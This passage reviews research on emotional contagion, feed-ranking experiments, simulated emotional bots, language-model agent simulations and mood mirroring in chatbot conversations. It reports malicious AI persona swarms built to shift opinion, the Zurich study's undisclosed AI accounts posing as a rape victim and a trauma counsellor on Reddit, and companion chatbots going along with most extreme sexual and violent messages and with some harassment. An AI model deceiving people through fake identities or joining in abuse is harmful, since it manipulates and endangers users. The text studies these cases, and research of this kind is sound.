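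Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) looked for contagion without altering what anyone saw. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, they report that rain changed the emotional tone of people's Facebook updates and of updates by their friends in cities where it was not raining. Friends often have similar moods because they are similar people or live through the same events, but neither explains why one person's mood would change with the rain in a friend's city.

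*Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week and compared the emotions they had been exposed to with those expected from a null model. *Interplay between Emotional Dynamics and Network Structure on the Social Media Vent* (Takahashi and Tsugawa, 2026) cites this study as evidence that positive emotions spread more readily than negative ones.

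Takahashi and Tsugawa's own study did not rely on word counts, because Vent users must label the emotion behind each post. They analysed about a million posts, checking what the accounts each user followed had posted in the three hours before the user's own post. In all seven emotion categories, posts with the same label were more common than the baseline. The ratio was 1.61 for "positivity", which includes feeling hopeful or determined, and 1.28 for surprise. Happy posts were also 3% more common than the baseline before someone posted in anger, which is the reverse of contagion.

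The baseline pooled all users' timelines, which makes the ratios hard to interpret. If habitually sad people follow one another, their sad posts will come after unusually sad timelines even if no one influences anyone else. Takahashi and Tsugawa acknowledge that this could affect their results, as could events that many users react to at once. Comparing each user's timeline with that user's normal timeline would remove much of the problem.

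They also found that people whose emotions tended to match recent changes in their timelines were clustered together, following one another directly about eight times as often as in a randomly rewired network. If some of that matching is contagion, a mood could spread through one part of a network and hardly reach the rest. In the model, however, all agents read the same emotional field.

### Whether moral outrage travels further

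Even if emotional messages affect every reader equally, some could reach many more readers than others. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady et al., 2017) analysed more than 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "evil" or "shame", was associated with about 20% more retweets. At that rate, a tweet with three such words would get about 73% more retweets than one with none.

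Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn (2021) disputed the finding in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*. They tested how well the moral-contagion model predicted retweets in new data and how much the result depended on the choice of analysis. The model did no better than "XYZ contagion", a deliberately absurd model they built that counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. In noisy data of this size, a statistically significant association may reflect something else about the tweets, such as their length or who wrote them.

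Brady and Jay Van Bavel responded with a preregistered replication and a pooled analysis, which again found a positive association, though a smaller one. These results address the concern that the first result was a fluke of one dataset, but not the objection that the association might not be causal.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, which altered people's feeds, as causal evidence that toxic posts attract more engagement. But people can share an outraged post without catching its outrage, for example to mock it or to warn others. Whether outrage travels further matters for the model because the model gives every message the same weight in the emotional field. If it does, a small number of angry writers could supply much of what everyone reads.

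### From hostile posts to hostile feelings

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed how much political hostility people saw. The final version was published in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity and support for political violence, and posts with at least four of them counted as hostile.

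After three days with normal feeds, the extension moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds for a week, cutting exposure by 91% relative to a control group. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's own politics, raising exposure by 23%. The figures below are differences from each experiment's control group on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
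|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while browsing | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while browsing | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while browsing | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Calm and excitement, while browsing | no significant effect | no significant effect |

Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few probably adjusted their answers to please the researchers. The estimates are imprecise, though, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 for the first figure.

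This is better evidence of a change in feeling than the Facebook experiment provides, because Piccardi and colleagues asked people how they felt. But the hostile posts contained accusations as well as anger, and either could have made readers colder towards the other party. When participants looked back on the week, those in the treated groups reported no significant difference in emotion, although the difference in warmth remained. Perhaps brief anger leaves a more lasting dislike, or perhaps the accusations caused the dislike directly and also made people angry. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to present the same accusations in both calm and angry language.

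Participants who saw more hostile posts did not post or reply significantly more, and hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts. The study therefore found no evidence that reading emotional messages leads people to write new ones, which is what keeps discussions going in the model. With this sample, the study could have missed a small effect.

### Longer experiments in 2026

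Stray and colleagues tested five ways of reordering or adding to feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Taken together, the changes reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people rated their own party less warmly.

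One algorithm, which promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations. Promoting the constructive posts alone had no significant effect, although the difference between the two algorithms was not statistically significant either. Another algorithm, which added news from a range of reliable outlets, reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, but its users reported worse experiences on the platforms. This suggests that polarisation can fall without the feed becoming more pleasant, which would be hard to explain if bad feeling alone drove people apart.

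*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, also reports that the short surveys inside people's feeds found no effects. The team had collected 1.2 million posts and comments by participants but had not yet analysed their text. Those posts could show whether people who read less outrage also write less of it.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with a chronological one for seven weeks. According to the summary in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), people who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their opinions, but their affective polarisation did not change. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had discovered through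 the algorithm.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which introduced chronological feeds or reduced posts from like-minded sources, also left polarisation unchanged. To reconcile the findings, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, whereas changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. Adding news is an exception to this pattern, because it succeeded.

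### From mood to opinion

Few experiments test how changing people's emotions affects their views on policy. *Emotions and Policy Views* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the abstract of a paper that describes two such experiments. The researchers showed Americans videos intended to induce positive or negative emotions. Negative emotions raised support for trade protection, restrictions on immigration, redistribution and climate policies.

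The list includes both left-wing and right-wing causes, so bad moods did not simply make people more conservative or more liberal. The result resembles how the average mood in the model pushes everyone's opinion in the same direction. But an average shift in support cannot show whether emotion also strengthened the views people already leaned towards, which is what splits opinion in the model. To test this, researchers would have to measure opinions beforehand and check whether mild supporters and mild opponents moved apart.

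### Tests of the model itself

*Text Mining and Computational Modeling of Collective Emotions in Online Discussions* (Andre, 2020), a master's thesis supervised by Garcia, takes up part of Schweitzer and colleagues' proposal to test their model on forum discussions. It simulates the 2010 model of collective emotions and compares it with reader comments from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. It also examines whether a comment's emotional tone is related to its upvotes and downvotes, and checks LIWC's scores against labels by the newspaper's moderators. But the 2010 model has no equation for opinions, and votes on a comment measure how readers received it rather than their views on the issue.

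Garcia and Schweitzer later used a different mechanism in *An agent-based model of multi-dimensional opinion dynamics and opinion alignment* (2020), written with Simon Schweighofer. In this model, people adjust their opinions on several issues to reduce inconsistency with those they like or dislike. The model represents emotion as a person's resistance to changing their mind, and emotion does not spread between people.

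### Other explanations of polarisation

Partisan sorting means that people's opinions on different issues line up with their party and with each other. Suppose a town is evenly divided over a library and a bypass, and each party contains equal numbers of supporters and opponents of each project. Ten years later, one party supports both projects and the other opposes both, but the town as a whole is still evenly divided on each. Sorting would therefore produce stronger links between issues even if opinions on each were no more extreme. We would have no reason to expect this from contagion on a single issue.

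Explanations based on group identity hold that people dislike the other party because it is the other party. If so, hostility should persist even when the parties agree and nobody is upset. The strongest version is one researcher's hypothesis in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which predicts that changing the ideological mix of people's feeds for six months would leave affective polarisation unchanged because identities are stable. Gauthier and colleagues' null result is compatible with this prediction. Stray and colleagues did find an effect over six months, but it was small, and most of their algorithms changed more than the ideological mix.

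A reader's response may also depend on the group identity of the person expressing the emotion. In *Affective divergence*, Max Weisbuch and Nalini Ambady (2008) found that people's automatic responses to fearful and joyful faces depended on whether the face belonged to a member of their own group. In the model, an opponent's joy cheers up a happy reader as much as a friend's does.

A third explanation is repulsion, in which people move away from opponents' views when they encounter them. If so, even a calm and courteous opposing post should push people away, whereas in the model it has no effect. The evidence is mixed. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to follow a bot that reposted messages from the other side, and Republicans became more conservative. Ro'ee Levy (2021) found that people who subscribed to opposing news outlets on Facebook became slightly less hostile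 to the other party. Repulsion also cannot easily explain why seeing more hostile posts made Piccardi and colleagues' participants colder towards the other party, because those posts came from the participants' own side. Anger caught from allies or loyalty to their shared group could explain it.

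## Can emotional bots in a shared chat or feed set the mood?

The feed experiments changed how much emotional content from other people each participant saw. A bot adds emotional messages of its own, and can keep posting them after the people in the discussion have calmed down. Physicists began simulating this about ten years before chatbots built on large language models became common.

### A bot in the Ubuntu chat channel

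Tadić and Šuvakov (2013), in *Can Human-Like Bots Control Collective Mood*, simulated a public chat channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system. They used a year of real data to set the arrival times of new users, the number of messages each user wrote and the delays between messages. They had no such data on how moods change, so they chose the equations for mood themselves.

As in the opinion model, agents have a valence and an arousal, and more aroused agents are more likely to write. An agent's message carries its current mood and goes either to one other agent or to the whole channel. An agent's mood responds to two averages, both covering the last two minutes. One, $h_i$, covers the messages addressed to that agent, and the other, $h_{\text{common}}$, covers everything in the channel:

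$$\text{influence on agent } i=\frac{h_i+q\,h_{\text{common}}}{1+q}$$

The number $q$ sets how much weight agents give the channel. The channel has 29% of the weight at $q=0.4$ and 9% at $q=0.1$, and personal messages have the rest.

Agents in Tadić and Šuvakov's model respond most to messages that don't match their own mood, whereas agents in Schweitzer and colleagues' model respond only to messages that do. For a cheerful agent, negative messages have a weight of 1 and positive ones a weight of 0.43. For a gloomy agent, the weights are reversed. If half the emotional messages are positive and half negative, cheerful agents become less cheerful and gloomy agents less gloomy. This is emotional contagion in the ordinary sense, but Tadić and Šuvakov assumed it because it seemed plausible.

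Unlike the agents, the bot keeps the same emotion whatever the others write. It tends to wait less between messages than they do, about ten minutes on average, and it never leaves or runs out of messages. It also posts everything to the common channel, so $q$ determines how much its messages count.

Without a bot, positive and negative messages were roughly balanced. Tadić and Šuvakov measured the balance as the number of positive messages minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total, excluding the bot's own messages. It averaged +0.81 with a bot that always expressed joy and −0.71 with one that always expressed misery, so about 90% of the agents' emotional messages were positive in the first case and about 86% were negative in the second.

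Tadić and Šuvakov concluded that positive bots were slightly more effective, but their equations favour positive emotion. They multiply the influence on an agent by $1+0.5(v-v^3)$, where $v$ is the agent's valence. This factor is 1.19 at a valence of +0.58 and 0.81 at −0.58, so an agent in a good mood responds almost one and a half times as strongly as one in an equally bad mood. The published equations otherwise treat joy and misery the same. The joyful bot's advantage must therefore come from this factor or from chance, and it doesn't show that joy is more contagious among people.

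Šuvakov and Tadić (2014), in *Collective emotion dynamics in chats with agents, moderators and Bots*, varied the share of messages that simulated moderators passed to a bot, which replied to individual agents instead of posting to the channel. The larger the share, the faster the emotion it expressed built up across the network. The positive bot again had the stronger effect, but it expressed enthusiasm, which is highly activating, while the negative bot expressed shame, which is not. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of valence from that of arousal.

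In the 2013 simulations, some bots switched between joy and misery every three days, and the mood of the channel switched with them. Tadić and Šuvakov also looked at bursts, which are runs of emotional messages between two quiet moments. A bot with a fixed emotion made bursts in its own tone larger and bursts in the opposite tone rare. Alternating bots strengthened the mood swings in both directions and produced larger bursts. Very large bursts were more common when agents paid more attention to the channel.

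These simulations describe a small conversation. Even with the higher value of $q$, only about two and a half agents were active at a time, on average, in the runs with alternating bots. Because agents respond to the average message, a bot that posts every ten minutes would have much less influence in a feed where thousands of people are writing.

### The same bot messages sent to people and to agents

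*The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (Tadić, Gligorijević and colleagues, 2014) combined an experiment on people with a simulation. In the experiment, 91 people aged 18 to 52 each chatted for seven minutes with a positive, a negative and a neutral bot, in random order. The positive bot was polite and supportive and looked for similarities with the user. The negative bot was confrontational and focused on differences, and the neutral bot was businesslike and ignored expressions of emotion. All three were scripted programs that chose replies from templates and sometimes added or removed emotional words. The participants knew they were talking to a machine.

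With the negative bot, participants used fewer positive words, more angry words and fewer expressions of agreement than with the positive one. They also reported corresponding changes in their own feelings, which were the largest effects in the questionnaire.

However, the bots differed in behaviour as well as tone. Someone who writes angrily to a rude bot may be objecting to its rudeness rather than catching its mood. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed a bot that was gloomy but cooperative.

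The arousal results fit the opinion model less well. In the model, negative messages arouse readers as much as positive ones, but participants' words indicated lower arousal with the negative bot. They also wrote about the same amount, at the same speed, to all three bots. Tadić and colleagues suggest people took a passive stance because they knew the bot was a machine. The arousal scores are rough because they come from a list of 1,034 words with fixed ratings.

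Each participant talked to the bot alone, so no mood could pass from one participant to another. To study how a mood might spread, Tadić and colleagues placed 91 agents in a larger simulated network. The bot sent each agent the sequence of emotional values it had sent one of the participants, and repeated the sequence when it ran out. It sent neutral messages to everyone else in the network. The 91 agents could also write to one another and to the rest of the network.

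The network began with a balance of positive and negative messages. Longer runs of messages in the bot's tone then appeared, and the overall balance slowly shifted toward that tone, even though the bot had sent no emotional messages to most agents. When the bot's messages became sparse, both moods returned among the 91 agents. The design made it easier for the bot to influence the mood, because 40 of the 91 were moderators, who replied faster than ordinary agents and could write without limit.

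Tadić and colleagues also found two groups among the 91 agents, a large one that carried the dominant emotion and a smaller one with the opposite emotion. They grouped agents by whether their valence rose and fell together, not by whether it was high or low, so the split isn't necessarily a small-scale version of polarisation. They also found a large and a small group when the bot was neutral, so the bot's emotion can't have caused the split.

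The experiment tested whether a bot's tone affects the person it is talking to. The study used equations to model the spread from that person to others, but did not test it. Both parts dealt with mood rather than opinion, so they cannot show whether a bot would bring people's views on any issue closer together or drive them further apart.

### One bot, opposed bots and many bots

Schweitzer and colleagues' model does connect mood to opinion, and its term for outside input, $I_\pm$, can represent a bot. Suppose that the bot posts positive messages without pause at the standard strength, so that $I_+=s=0.6$, and that nobody else writes. The field settles where the bot's input balances the fading of old messages:

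$$h_+=\frac{0.6}{0.7}\approx 0.86$$

Strong moods can sustain themselves once the field exceeds 0.5, which happens after about 1.25 units of time. Cheerful agents then settle at a valence of about +0.65. Gloomy agents drift towards neutral, and random noise moves some of them into a good mood. A single constantly active bot can therefore give the whole group a common mood, but it barely gets them to write. A field of 0.86 holds arousal at about 0.09, just below the lowest threshold for writing, so agents write only when random noise pushes them over it.

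The table compares this bot with two other cases. It leaves out the agents' own messages, uses $\alpha_3=-5$ and corrects the sign error in the published equation. It assumes that everyone is in a good mood when all the bots are positive, and that good and bad moods are equally common when the bots are opposed.

| Bots | $h_+$ | $h_-$ | Lasting moods | Stable opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 0.86 | 0 | +0.65 | +0.42 and −0.35 |
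| One positive, one negative | 0.86 | 0.86 | +0.65 and −0.65 | +0.57 and −0.57 |
| Ten positive | 8.57 | 0 | +0.97 | +1.35 and −1.25 |

The single positive bot gives the group a shared mood but not a shared opinion. In a town arguing about its library, everyone would become cheerful, but supporters and opponents would stay divided.

Two opposed bots sustain two moods and push opinions further apart instead of cancelling out, because the parameter that splits opinions depends on the total amount of emotion. That total is 1.71, above the level of about 1.4 at which emotional discussion can sustain itself. The agents would start adding many messages of their own, so the true figures would be higher than those in the table.

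Ten positive bots move the two camps further apart still. With one bot, the push from the shared good mood is about half the strength needed to eliminate the negative camp, and with ten it is only a fifth of the strength needed. The resulting opinions lie outside the usual range of −1 to +1, which suggests that the published parameters don't suit so much activity. Under the other reading of the model, in which $h_+-h_-$ is used in place of average valence with a single constant of 0.1, four positive bots are enough to leave only the positive opinion.

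The figure of 0.86 is in arbitrary units, so it is not a measurement. If each message were half as strong, the field would be 0.43 and no strong mood could last. The unit of time can be estimated at about 80 seconds, because moods in the model fade at a rate of 0.5 per unit and Garcia and colleagues measured a rate of 0.37 per minute. The strength of a real message can't be estimated this way. If that experiment's estimate of $b_1$ is right, no number of bots could produce the lasting moods in the table.

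Schweitzer and colleagues also leave out dilution. They add up all the messages, so a bot contributes 0.86 to the field whether ten people are writing or ten million. In Tadić and Šuvakov's model, agents respond to an average, so the bot matters less as other people write more. An average is more realistic for a feed, since people read only a limited number of posts. The two models also give different results for opposed bots. In Tadić and Šuvakov's Ubuntu simulation, an even mix of messages draws everyone towards neutral. The laboratory and Facebook results fit the averaging rule better, so a bot in a busy feed is more likely to shift everyone's mood a little than to create two lasting emotional camps.

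### Coordinated AI personas

One way to overcome dilution is to run a very large number of accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, including Schweitzer and Garcia, describe how this could work in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026). They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue a shared aim while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

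Older operations show that a campaign can post a lot and still reach few people. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Russian Internet Research Agency, which ran fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election. The research found that only 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and it detected no effects on opinions or turnout. The opinion model would not capture this uneven exposure, because all its agents read everything. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove some of the limits on such campaigns, which depended on human staff to write and adjust the messages.

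Emotion plays a small part in their argument. They suggest that a swarm could tailor misleading information to each community's "linguistic, cultural, and emotional markers" and so keep communities apart. To represent that, the opinion model would need a separate emotional field for each community, because with one shared field the bots can only affect the mood of the whole population.

Their main explanation of how swarms could change opinions is instead that when many seemingly independent accounts agree, people may conclude that most of the public does too and adjust their own views to fit. Suppose that thirty fake residents post, without emotion, in favour of closing the town's library. The emotional model predicts no effect, but real residents might still come to think that closure is popular. A successful swarm would therefore be evidence of emotional contagion only if angry or joyful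 accounts changed more minds than calm ones making the same case.

Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms to depend on how platforms rank posts and check accounts. They also mention developments that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. They warn about what the technology makes possible, but they do not measure how swarms affect moods or opinions.

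### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView without the users' knowledge. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses 1,532 of the released comments, or about ten a day.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm, and that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator. The university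 later said the results would not be published, and Reddit considered legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The experiment shows that AI accounts can argue with people in a public forum for months before most users learn about them. It provides much less evidence about collective mood. The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a study of persuasion, which can work without changing how people feel. The users were also unusual because they had asked for arguments against their own views.

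Some of the invented identities were probably moving, but a first-person account of rape can simultaneously distress readers, give the writer authority and serve as evidence for a claim. *How Far Did They Go?* classifies such tactics in the comments. This helps describe what the accounts did but can't show which tactic affected readers. To isolate the effect of emotion, the accounts would have had to make the same argument with and without the distressing story. Measuring any effect on the forum's mood would also have required comparing threads with AI comments to similar threads without them.

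### Simulations made only of language-model agents

A simulation without people avoids the ethical problems of the Zurich experiment. Researchers can give each agent in a network an opinion, have a language model write its messages and watch what happens. The text is far more realistic than the plus and minus signs in the older models, but the results may reflect the language model's behaviour more than people's.

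In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) ran the same simulation with two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. Their 100 agents debated whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. In the balanced version, half the agents strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed at the start. In each of 100 rounds, every agent received an argument from a randomly chosen neighbour and accepted, rejected or ignored it. Accepting moved the agent one step towards the neighbour's opinion on a seven-point scale, and rejecting moved it one step away. The researchers also varied how strongly the network connected agents to others who shared their starting opinion.

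The Llama agents left the two extremes and drifted towards mild or moderate agreement, unless the network connected only like-minded agents. On networks with plenty of contact between the camps, most of the change took about 20 rounds. The Gemma agents hardly changed their opinions on any network, and the population stayed split in half. A researcher's conclusion about whether debate brings opposed groups closer might therefore depend on which model they used.

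The instructions also mattered. When Cau and colleagues told each agent how opinions were distributed among its neighbours, the Gemma agents began to change their opinions too, mostly on networks that mixed the two camps. Both models are small, so larger ones might behave differently, and the study covered only one topic. But the results show that the choice of model alone can determine whether a simulation ends in near-agreement or polarisation.

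*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) helps to explain such results. The researchers had pairs of agents discuss 12 topics, from climate change to pizza and sushi, using six models. For each topic, opinions tended to move to a particular position within one or two rounds, wherever the agents had started. With most models, this was largely the position the model gave when asked on its own. Grok differed in that the distance between its two agents stayed about the same.

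Brockers and colleagues also trained one of the models further on strongly opinionated messages about climate change, and the position its agents converged on shifted accordingly. So agents built on the same model, which are less independent of one another than people are, may come to agree because of their shared training rather than because they persuaded one another.

This is a particular problem for studying emotional contagion, because the agents may write furious messages without having anything like human arousal. In Cau and colleagues' simulation, every agent took a turn in every round, so emotion could not affect who spoke.

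Longer simulations have similar limits. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network for AI agents only. Over a year, agents that followed one another wrote increasingly similar posts, which suggests that they influenced one another. However, their toxic posts spread through the network differently from the way toxic posts spread among people, and their writing became easier to distinguish from human writing over time.

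Language-model agents are more useful as a source of text for people to read. *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025) places human participants among the agents and measures the humans' responses. In *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025), participants rated the discussion in a polarised network as much more emotional, by about 1.5 standard deviations. People can therefore easily recognise emotion in a feed written by AI, but they may recognise anger in a message without becoming angry. The polarised discussion also seemed more focused on groups and less uncertain, so a change in participants' opinions would not show that emotion was the cause.

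## Do moods pass between a person and a chatbot?

The scripted bots in the 2014 experiment kept the same tone whatever people wrote to them. A chatbot built on a large language model responds to what the user writes, so each can influence the other. If a gloomy user makes the chatbot's replies gloomier, and those replies make the user gloomier still, the conversation could intensify the user's mood with nobody else involved. Whether it does depends on how strongly each side responds to the other.

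### Five minutes with GPT-4

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared 334 people who talked with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 with 193 people who wrote journal entries on the same topics. The chatbot users each had three conversations of about five minutes, on topics drawn at random from a list that included gratitude, guilt, depression and hurt feelings. The journal writers spent about a minute on each topic. After every conversation or entry, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

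Chatbot users were happier than journal writers on nine of the 12 topics both groups covered, and the difference was greater for unpleasant topics. Some of this difference may reflect the passing of time. Journal writers gave their rating about a minute after they began to recall a painful event, and chatbot users after about five minutes. In Garcia and colleagues' experiments, moods lost half their strength in under two minutes. The groups also differed in average age (37 and 45) and in the share of women (62% and 43%), although the pattern remained when Heffner and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education and symptoms of depression. The chatbot users' opening messages, written before the chatbot replied, matched the journal entries in length and tone.

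A separate copy of GPT-4 scored the emotional tone of the text from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). Across whole conversations, the chatbot's tone followed the user's:

$$\text{chatbot's tone}=3.9+0.59\times\text{user's tone}$$

The chatbot tends to answer in the user's own emotional tone, which is called mirroring, but it also leans positive. The formula predicts an average tone of about 5.1 in replies to a user at 2 and about 8.6 in replies to a user at 8, so a six-point gap between users shrinks to about 3.5 points between the replies. The predicted reply is more positive than the user for anyone below about 9.5, and in the data the chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases.

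Tone was weakly related to how people felt. Each extra point of positive tone in the chatbot's messages was associated with 0.94 more points of happiness out of 100, and each extra point in the user's own messages with 1.19 more.

Heffner and colleagues explain the rise in happiness by "sentiment prediction errors", the gaps between the tone people expect to use and the tone they do use. They assume that users expect their first message to be neutral, which is a score of 5, and later messages to match the first. Someone who starts at 2 and ends at 6 has a first error of −3 and a last error of +4. With the fitted weights of 2.20 and 0.97, the first error lowers predicted happiness by 6.6 points and the last one raises it by 3.9. Because Heffner and colleagues didn't ask users what they expected, the result shows that happiness is related to how people begin and end a conversation, but not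 that surprise at their own words makes them happier.

### How much of a mood survives each exchange

Averages over a whole conversation cannot show who followed whom. Heffner and colleagues therefore also used each side's previous tone to predict both sides' next tone. Let $u_t$ and $c_t$ be how far the user's and the chatbot's tones are from their usual levels in exchange $t$, where an exchange is one message from each side. The estimates give

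$$u_{t+1}=0.21\,u_t+0.35\,c_t$$

$$c_{t+1}=0.35\,u_t+0.18\,c_t$$

The two values of 0.35 measure how strongly each side's tone follows the other's. The values 0.21 and 0.18 measure how much the user's and the chatbot's tones, respectively, persist on their own.

The loop gain is the share of a change in mood that survives one full exchange. To find it, suppose that both departures shrink by the same factor $\lambda$ each time. Substituting this into the two equations gives

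$$(0.21-\lambda)(0.18-\lambda)=0.35^2$$

The solutions are about 0.55 and −0.16. The effect of the second almost disappears after one exchange, so the first is the loop gain, and a bad mood loses nearly half its strength with each exchange. For example, if both sides start 4 points below their usual tone, the user is 2.2 points below it after one exchange, 1.2 after two and 0.7 after three.

For a mood to sustain itself, the loop gain would have to reach 1, which happens when the product of the two cross-effects equals $(1-0.21)(1-0.18)$, or about 0.65. The measured product is only 0.12. Even if the chatbot fully matched every change in the user's tone, raising its coefficient from 0.35 to 1, the loop gain would be about 0.79. To bring it to 1, the chatbot would have to answer each change with one almost twice as large, because users shift only about a third as far as the chatbot does.

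Mirroring can still make a bad mood somewhat worse while its cause lasts. If bad news kept pushing a user's tone down by one point per exchange, the tone would settle 1.27 points below normal with a chatbot whose own tone never changed. With the measured amount of mirroring, it would settle 1.56 points below normal, 23% further.

In these estimates, a disturbed mood returns to a single resting level, unlike the two lasting moods in Schweitzer and colleagues' model.

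The chatbot had the most influence on people discussing negative topics, who were also the most at risk of a downward spiral, and its tone was usually brighter than theirs. Its previous tone accounted for 69% of the explained variation in users' next tone on negative topics, compared with 46% on positive ones. Users' tone rose by 0.94 points per exchange on negative topics and fell by 0.37 on positive ones. Some of the improvement on negative topics would probably have happened anyway, because the opening question asked for a painful story and people may have used milder language once they had told it.

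### How far to trust the estimate

If the errors in the four coefficients are independent, sampling error alone puts the loop gain between about 0.51 and 0.58. Uncertainty about the timing of the messages affects the estimate more. Heffner and colleagues relate each tone to the tones at the previous time step, but it is unclear whether the chatbot's coefficient refers to the message the chatbot is answering or to the one before. If it refers to the message being answered, the loop gain is about 0.42. The condition for a self-sustaining mood is the same in both cases.

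The method of measuring tone could make the estimate too low or too high. GPT-4 scored individual messages without seeing the rest of the conversation, and random scoring errors tend to make such coefficients too small. Differences between topics tend to make them too large, because two parties discussing a bereavement will both write sadly even if neither influences the other. The loop gain would reach 1 only if all four true coefficients were about 1.8 times their estimates.

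The equations also assume that people respond in the same proportion to weak and strong moods, so they would miss a spiral that began only beyond a certain level of distress. The conversations averaged fewer than four exchanges, too few to reveal a slow build-up. The researchers had also asked members of the general public to discuss set topics.

Heffner and colleagues collected their data between December 2023 and January 2024, using GPT-4 instructed to be "an empathic and therapeutic chatbot". The coefficients could differ for a companion app that plays a jealous lover, or for a newer model with different training. The study measured the tone of people's writing and their happiness, but not their opinions on any public issue.

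### Escalation in companion apps

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, taken from screenshots that users posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A program scored each message from 0 to 1 on each of eight emotions, and the researchers compared the user's scores with those of the chatbot's next reply.

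When users expressed more of any emotion, the chatbots did too, but to a lesser degree. For each one-point rise in a user's score, the chatbot's score for the same emotion rose by 0.33 for joy, 0.17 for sadness, 0.11 for anger and 0.07 for surprise. The figure for joy is close to the 0.35 that Heffner and colleagues found for overall tone, although the two scales are not directly comparable. On average, the chatbots expressed more joy and optimism than their users, slightly more sadness, and less anger and disgust.

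Chu and colleagues examined the first time in each conversation that a user's score for an emotion passed 0.5. In all eight cases, the chatbot's reply scored above the chatbots' average for that emotion. They call this escalation and write that chatbots "amplify" users' emotions. However, any mirroring would produce this result, because they compared the reply with the chatbots' average and not with the user's message. If a user's anger score jumps from 0.1 to 0.8, the measured coefficient predicts a rise of only about 0.08 in the chatbot's score. The coefficient would have to be above 1 for the chatbot to amplify the change.

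Another of their tests is less informative than it appears. They measured how similar the user's and chatbot's emotions were with a score called cosine similarity, and found an average of 0.46, significantly above zero. But emotion scores are never negative, so their cosine similarity cannot be either, and even unrelated messages would usually score above zero. A comparison with randomly paired users and chatbots is better evidence. Emotions followed each other more closely in real conversations than in random pairs, though a shared subject could explain part of this.

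The replies to abusive messages are more worrying. The chatbots played along with about 60–70% of extreme sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassment, and rarely refused or changed the subject. These percentages are rough, because a language model, GPT-4.1, classified the replies and agreed with human judges only 61% of the time. Playing along is also different from contagion. Someone who writes a violent scene with a chatbot may be enjoying it rather than feeling angry, even if both sides use furious language.

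Users chose which conversations to share, which could distort all these figures. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 angry messages, 100 of them angrily and 900 calmly. If users post half of the angry replies because they are funny or shocking, and 2% of the calm ones, the forum will contain 50 angry replies and 18 calm ones. About 74% of the replies on the forum would be angry, compared with 10% of all the chatbot's replies.

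The bias could also work the other way, because users enjoy posting replies that badly misjudge the mood. In one of Chu and colleagues' examples, a chatbot answered a message about suicide with a one-word farewell. They acknowledge that their collection contains too many extreme exchanges and does not represent ordinary use.

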